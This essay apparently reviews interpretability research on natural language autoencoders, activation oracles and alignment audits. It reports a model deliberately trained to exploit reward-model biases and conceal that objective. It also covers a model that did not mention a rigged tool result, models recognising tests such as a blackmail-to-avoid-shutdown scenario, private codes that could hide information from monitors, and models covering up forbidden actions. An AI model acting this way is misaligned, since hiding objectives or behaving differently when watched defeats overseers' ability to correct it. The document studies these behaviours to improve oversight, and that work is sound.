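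Dingeto ran a stricter version on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive (in a related control, it detected a topic known to be present in only 28% of cases). The reconstructions were good overall, so most of the score must come from the gist of the explanations. Paraphrasing the explanations hardly lowered the score, while hiding their content words ruined it.

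### Looking for hidden codes

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a private code that hides information in word order or odd phrasing. The meaning a person reads in the text would then differ from the information the reconstructor extracts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by altering explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French each caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training. Summarising the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered the FVE more, but those changes also remove information. So there is little sign of a code in the wording. The starting summaries seem to help prevent one, since the explanations became garbled in some early runs without them, even as the FVE rose.

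A code could also lie in the meaning. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Russian" whenever the activation represented Korean, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap. A French translation would say "russe", and the reconstruction would be as good as ever. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general point. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent relabelling of texts and $\sigma^{-1}$ its reverse. Then

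$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

where AV is the verbaliser and $\circ$ means that one step follows another, starting from the right. The two relabellings cancel, so no reconstruction score can reveal whether the words have their ordinary meanings.

Such codes appear in artificial settings. Dingeto trained small NLAs on template stories whose true content was known exactly, and in all five standard runs the reconstructor came to rely on false claims. A separately trained reconstructor relied far less on the false claims but still relied on the true ones.

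Real NLAs look better on this test. Denamganaï had the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA read the explanations from Qwen's, and vice versa. Qwen's explanations were about as informative to Gemma's reconstructor as to Qwen's own. Gemma's explanations were somewhat more informative to Gemma's own reconstructor, which suggests a partly private convention. Private codes therefore can't be the main reason for false claims in the explanations.

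The starting point may have a bigger influence. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA off with implausible explanations. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Because the two reconstructed almost equally well, this suggests that much of what makes an NLA sound sensible comes from the summaries it first learned to imitate.

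### From rabbit to mouse

Changing the explanations gives better evidence that they are related to the model's computation. Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given a line of verse that ends with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model already represents "rabbit" as a candidate for the end of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break, and the explanation mentioned rabbits repeatedly.

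They then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference to the model's activation at that one token:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{mouse}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{rabbit}})$$

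The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When it was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of about half. Some of the verses were strange, including one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The original explanation also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Its theme was useful enough to act on despite these invented details.

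A push towards "mouse" might make any model write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. The researchers acknowledge this and offer a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation increased odd answers more effectively than a random push did. The edit mentioned neither odd answers nor any particular number, so it seems to have changed how the model understood the situation. Both experiments test an idea that the researchers had already picked out of a long text, so they don't show that a reader could have picked the right one without knowing what to look for.

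### Telling a true account from a close rival

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a coat-check number identifies a coat without describing it. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

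Denamganaï tested this with near misses, which ordinary detection tests leave out. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two of its claims. The reader, another language model, saw only the NLA explanation and had to choose the true account. In an easier test, the wrong answers were accounts of other conversations.

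Some accounts sound more likely than others even without evidence, so the score measures how much better a reader ranks the accounts with the real explanation than with a shuffled, irrelevant one. A gain of 100% means a perfect ranking. If the true account beats 60% of its rivals when the evidence is irrelevant, a gain of 12% raises that to only about 65%. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers gained 58% to 74% on the easier version of the test, so the explanations identify the conversation. Against close rivals, the language model reader gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the conversation itself.

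An NLA is meant to reveal what the conversation doesn't show, so it may be unfair to judge one on facts that anyone can look up there. Denamganaï therefore added a question about the model's own processing: whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could find this information in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little from them.

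Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would probably reply that they use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means. This lowers the standard an explanation has to meet. But false leads take time to check, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has asked for tests of false positives, which here are explanations that report a thought the model isn't having.

In one control, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude thought it was being tested during 50 ordinary coding sessions. The explanations suggested this in two sessions, both about designing tests. That is reassuring, but with only 50 sessions, the underlying rate could be as high as about 14%. Bazzani and Mossing looked for explanations suggesting that a model knew it had made something up, and found them in about 1% of cases where it hadn't. If one passage in 1,000 contained a fabrication,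 this rate would produce about ten false alarms for each real case.

### Arithmetic in the head

Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt used math problems to look for reasoning that models don't write down. They had open models answer competition problems immediately, without showing any work, and read the NLA explanation from just before the answer. If a model worked through steps internally, the explanation might show them.

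Some explanations contained hints of steps, but rarely a coherent line of reasoning. In one of the best cases, the model had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some noise. In another, the model had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but the model answered 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. A strong language model could guess this apparent cause of the mistake from the question and the wrong answer alone, so the explanation may not be evidence of what happened inside the model.

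The main difficulty with the test is that a verbaliser that can work out roughly what the problem was and what the answer will be can also make up a plausible step between them. The failure to find steps is also only weak evidence that NLAs can't show them. The models got most of the problems wrong, so there may often have been no sound reasoning to find. The explanations also came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, where it may not yet have reached an answer.

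Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar but more lenient test, checking whether the explanation mentioned any technique that could plausibly have led to the model's answer. Results improved early in training and then got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that mentioning the solution method doesn't help reconstruction enough, so training gradually replaces it with information that helps more.

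### More than the input, or the same in other words

For neurons, testingthewaters proposed that an explanation should tell a person more than the prompt does. The same standard applies to these texts, but they could also help by making something in the prompt easier to see.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of turning activations into words. One puts an activation into the prompt of a model not trained for the task, and the other trains a model to answer questions about activations. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, using Llama 3, the trained method averaged 64% accuracy and the untrained one 38%. A copy of the model given only the original text also scored 64%, so such questions can't show whether a method extracts anything beyond what is in the input.

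The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people. When a person's country fitted their name, the trained method identified the country 72% of the time, although the model reading the activations had not been trained on the biographies. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries. They also trained the reading model, but not the model it was reading, on invented facts. The reading model then produced those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. The facts must have come from the reading model itself, because they could not have been in the activations.

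These experiments didn't include NLAs. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model whose activations it describes, so the two have nearly the same knowledge. That should help the verbaliser recognise what an activation contains, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a description was read from the activation or guessed, since both would draw on the same knowledge.

Bazzani and Mossing have more encouraging evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently contain clues that the model doesn't use well when it answers from the text.

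Apart from the model's general knowledge, an activation can't contain more about such facts than the text does. But as Denamganaï points out, an explanation could make a fact easier to use. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the explanations had little to add. That suggests NLAs may help weaker readers most, and a human overseer is often a weaker reader. But nobody in these studies gave the explanations to people, and Qwen had the benefit of reading text written by a version of itself.

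The advantage also seems to disappear for questions about cause and effect. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which readers using any of several methods, including NLAs, were no better than readers with only the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Asking an activation a question

An NLA explanation may not mention the property an overseer cares about, but an activation oracle lets the overseer ask about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes these oracles as language models that take activations as input and answer arbitrary questions about them, such as what language a text is in. They build on *LatentQA*, which pairs activations with questions whose answers are known, for instance because the prompt told the model how to behave. The oracles' training adds yes-or-no questions and practice at predicting the surrounding text.

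Asking a specific question can avoid the vagueness of a general summary. Someone auditing legal advice could ask whether a clause limits liability, whereas a general summary might be no more specific than "law". But the reader must already have the concept to think of the question.

The question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simply rewording the question could raise or lower their scores by ten percentage points. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an unrelated rationale about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers find these inventions harder to spot than an NLA's because the oracle can build a story around the question.

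Correct answers can mislead too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, much as Li and colleagues found with earlier methods. A negative answer doesn't show that a concept is absent either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be present in an activation even if the oracle can't put it into words.

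In Denamganaï's test with close rivals, an oracle's answer to one general request gave the reader a gain of 19%, a little more than the 12% from Qwen's NLA explanations but far less than the gain from the conversation itself. The oracle didn't have the rival accounts, so its answer couldn't address the points on which they differed. A reader who knew what to ask might have learned more.

The two tools may turn out to share some of their training. Oracles that started from an NLA's verbaliser did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations. But first training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation was simpler, often worked about as well, and needed fewer resources.

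For now, the strongest argument for unprompted explanations is that they can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA explanations had been mentioning Russian since well before the reply began.

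## Using explanations to find out what is wrong with a model

Researchers could tell from the mentions of Russian that something odd was happening, but not why. They look for the reason with an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved has objectives its developers didn't intend. Explanations have to meet a higher standard in an audit than in a detection test, where someone only has to say when a given feature fires. The auditor has to decide which of thousands of explanations matter, work out what they have in common, and make a claim that someone else can check.

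### A model that exploits its graders' mistakes

Scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer, so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created the problem themselves. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to pursue an objective it would not disclose.

The objective involves reward models, which developers often use to train language models to give the kinds of answer that people prefer. People can't rate every answer, so a reward model learns to imitate their ratings. It makes mistakes, and a language model that has learned about those mistakes could exploit them to get high scores for answers that users don't want.

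Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, which they call biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, Python code that names variables in an unidiomatic style, and medical answers that don't suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers generated documents that present these biases as fact, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study, and trained the model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. One of the 47 was that reward models give lower scores to any admission that their errors affect a model's behaviour, which helped keep the objective hidden.

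The model began to exploit the other five biases too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also adopted new ones. In one test, the prompt included an article claiming that reward models favor code blocks, along with an unrelated question about solar panels, and the model put a pointless code block in its answer. It was more likely to adopt such a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. So it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

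### Four human teams

Four teams of researchers who knew none of this then audited the model. One odd behavior of the model was ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model did this to exploit known reward-model biases, and to identify more than 90% of those biases. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

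| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | SAE features and leading prompts | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Leading prompts and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

One member of team 1 solved the game alone. They gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, checked which SAE features were active, and found one for reward-model bias. This feature led the researcher directly to the invented documents, which made up only 1 in 10,000 of those in the main training corpus.

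Team 2 began by listing the model's strange habits. It found a feature that fired when the model abruptly changed course to act on one of them, such as by adding a film recommendation to the end of an answer. The team then looked at features with similar directions. One of these led to 44 training examples, out of about 70,000, in which the organisers had accidentally left some hidden notes. By imitating the format of these notes, the team got the model to reveal more habits. When the team put a list of the habits into a single prompt, the feature for reward-model bias was the eighth most active.

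Team 3 wrote the start of a private-looking note, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue it hundreds of times. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the documents through a different clue, a made-up name that appeared in two places.

Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the habits and never identified the cause. It did notice that the model, when asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, gave an average score of 8.5. But "sycophantic" is a vague explanation. It would also fit a model that merely flatters its users, and it wouldn't lead anyone to expect chocolate in a recipe.

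The game doesn't show that auditors need SAEs. Team 3 finished sooner than team 2 without them, and Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to team 1's sentence would have turned up the same documents. For some other prompts, SAE features worked better than such a search. Team 1 also learned the secret mostly by reading the documents, so the feature helped more with finding data than with explaining the model. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their times are weak evidence about which tool is best. But Nanda, commenting on Marks and colleagues' summary, called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are.

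### AI agents audit the same model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The agent could always talk to the model, and in some runs it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. It won if it established in its report that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

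In earlier experiments with agents, SAEs helped only if their own training data included the invented documents, so they might have been working as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text without those documents.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
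| First stage only, including the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All stages | More wins | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement of the method. Searching worked well when agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

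SAE features helped agents recognise individual habits. There was a feature for chocolate in recipes, for instance, but agents didn't find one for the idea that connected the habits. A typical winning run with an NLA also started with chocolate in a recipe. The agent then read the NLA explanations of the model's answer, some of which described the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. But agents with NLAs didn't find significantly more habits than agents without them.

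A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an earlier agent that solved the game 13% of the time with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many runs raised its success rate to 42%. The two studies used different agents and set-ups, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but pooling might help with NLAs too. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. But eight or nine of the ten reports would typically be wrong, and someone would have to pick out the right one.

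The NLA also seems to have had an easier task here than it would in a real audit. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often named particular biases but not the general idea. An auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

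The verbaliser was a copy of the model under audit, so it had also learned from the invented documents. Its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" That detail may have come from the verbaliser's own training instead of the activation, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. This matters little for discovering the secret, because the copy and the original learned the same one, but it matters more for the claim that the model was acting on the secret when it added the chocolate. Running the same NLA on a version of Haiku that had never seen the documents could help check this. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, the verbaliser must be supplying them.

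### Why the broad idea was more useful

In this game, the broad explanation was more useful than the narrow ones because it let auditors predict new cases, whereas the broad label "law" in the contracts example was almost useless for predicting what a feature would do. Someone who knew all 47 trained habits would have had no reason to expect the other five, let alone a code block in an answer about solar panels. All of these follow from the broad explanation, "it does whatever it has learned that reward models overrate". That explanation covers recipes, poems, code and medical advice, but it is still distinct because it also rules things out. For example, the model was less inclined to copy the supposed tastes of mathematicians.

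The broad idea also gave auditors a way to find the details. When asked about the Oxford study, the model could describe it and list all 52 biases. An auditor who knew only about the chocolate would have had to find the other biases one at a time. The two explanations also suggest different repairs. A developer who knew only about the chocolate might train the model to stop adding it, which would leave the model's objective unchanged.

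The narrow explanations still matter because some habits are worse than others. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the model would want to know that it discourages people from seeing a doctor, and nobody could infer that from the phrase "reward-model bias" alone. It was useful to notice a few habits first, then find the idea behind them, and then use that idea to search for others.

### How "Russian" led to faulty training data

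Nobody had planted the problems in Claude Opus 4.6, so there was no known answer to check the auditors' conclusions against. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one of these conversations, the NLA explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian.

This was a rough reading from a method that often invents details. It also had a possible innocent explanation, because the message mentioned vodka, which either the model or the verbaliser might have associated with Russia. But "Russian" appeared in the explanations before "vodka" appeared in the message, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

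They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations named the language of the reply well before the reply started, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. So the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

The researchers still had to explain why the model was so sensitive to faint signs of a user's first language. They suspected that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply mistakenly left in the original language. A model would do better on such examples if it could guess the original language from small traces in the translation. When the researchers looked, they found such examples in the training data.

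The final diagnosis was far more precise than anything in the NLA explanations. The explanations gave the researchers a theme, and they worked out the rest because they knew how developers prepare training data and what can go wrong. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be an even better test of whether those examples caused the problem.

### The tool that returned 492

In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a simple sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the user couldn't see the tool's output. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

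Some of the NLA explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave the answer, but not at the tokens leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. Someone who read only the explanations, without checking where the references to deception appeared, might have concluded that the model was lying. Other explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer.

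To check this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the first had more influence. Narrow features like these had been little help in the hidden-objective game because they didn't capture the general idea. They were useful here because the researchers wanted to know which of two numbers had determined the answer.

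The researchers' account of the 492 case is plausible, but the graph mainly supports one part of it, that the model relied on its own earlier answer. The other part, that the model didn't intend to deceive, depends on the lack of references to deception in the NLA explanations for earlier tokens, and NLAs can miss things. In a separate test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA explanations for the tokens right next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion.

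### Suspicions that a model doesn't express

Audits can also mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but the NLA explanations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model.

Nobody can directly check whether a model suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether the NLA's results changed when they should. According to Anthropic, the explanations showed signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. These signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested,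 and less common when they pushed the other way. The signs also tended to become less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more like real requests, though several of those differences were small enough to be chance.

These checks show that the measure tends to move in the right direction, but not that its level is accurate. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them showed suspicion. With this rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of conversations in which the model suspected nothing. The researchers therefore recommend the measure for comparing tests, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects one.

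### Two laboratories change direction

In all of these cases, auditors learned something useful about a model that they mostly didn't understand. Some researchers think the field should aim for that. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team had earlier reported negative results from using SAEs on practical tasks. It now wants to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to measure progress with tasks that have a clear result.

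Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a basic classifier on its activations, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where adding a vector to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda has become pessimistic about the original goal. In the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of his view, the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because there is no visible path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

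The audits mostly support trying simple methods first. Keyword search beat more sophisticated tools when the agent searched the right data, and team 3 needed only leading prompts and a search box. The same pattern appeared in a larger set of tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which built 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including opposition to AI regulation. Its auditing agent did best with tools that don't use the model's internals.

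Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had switched much of its effort to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

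Researchers have good reason to look inside models, even if nobody can explain everything they find there. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Another is that newer models' written output shows less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so researchers who only read its output are likely to miss more.

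### The case for seeking complete explanations

Partial explanations are much better for finding problems in a model than for ruling them out, which is the best reason to keep trying for complete ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit would detect one 13% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%. If ten independent audits found nothing, it would fall to about 3%, but audits that use the same tools probably miss the same things. Marks and colleagues hope that audits will eventually support assurances that a model is safe. That would require either much higher detection rates or an account of the model complete enough to make a hidden objective unlikely.

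Understanding could also help with problems that nobody has thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that reverse engineering might help researchers anticipate safety problems in powerful models that don't exist yet, and testingthewaters returns to this argument. Practical tasks are less suited to this, since somebody has to know what a problem is before turning it into a task. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a related point about research in general, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out.

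*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that trying to be practical may also distort the research. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and they have to compete with methods that need far fewer and never look inside the model. The projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods on some measure, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. In this view, NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may be invented.

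That seems too harsh on NLAs, given what they contributed to the Russian case. The pragmatic approach also leaves room for open-ended exploration. Nanda and colleagues allow it if researchers limit the time they spend on it and then test what they find on a practical task. But the criticism identifies a weakness of NLAs. In the 492 case, researchers could use an attribution graph to test part of the story because tools that break a model into parts already existed. If the field stopped developing such tools, researchers would have fewer independent ways to check what an NLA produces.

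The case for putting much more effort into the complete approach depends largely on whether it can work. Cammarata thinks it is far more likely to work than most researchers believed, partly because AI agents can run experiments on neurons on a huge scale. If he is right, the work needed to understand a model may fall quickly. So far, though, the pragmatists have done better in audits. None of the successes described here required a complete explanation, and nobody has yet produced one for a large model.

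### The auditors were not typical overseers

In the 2026 game, an AI agent did the auditing and another AI model graded its reports. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the grader agreed with them. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. This rule seems fair, but it probably helped the NLA. The game did not test whether a person could reach the right conclusion from the same explanations.

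The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also considerably more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model it was auditing. An overseer of a frontier model is less capable than the model. The secret was also easy to put into words, because the researchers had implanted it with documents written in English. A strong model might develop an objective that nobody has already described.

The people who solved the original game and diagnosed the problems in Opus 4.6 were AI researchers. When one of them saw a feature for reward-model bias, they knew what the phrase meant. A doctor or lawyer overseeing the same model might never have heard of reward models and could easily have missed the most important clue. In the Russian case, the doctor or lawyer might have noticed the theme but probably would not have suspected a mistake in preparing the training data.

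The amount of text is another obstacle for people. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens, which would take a person roughly 250 hours to read. The person would need an AI to choose which explanations to show, and could miss the problem if the AI chose poorly.

A fairer test of human oversight would give the same NLA explanations to AI researchers, professionals from other fields and an AI agent. Some of the explanations should come from models with no hidden objective, since the published games used a model that had one. The results would show how often each group found a real problem, and how often people saw a hidden objective that wasn't there.
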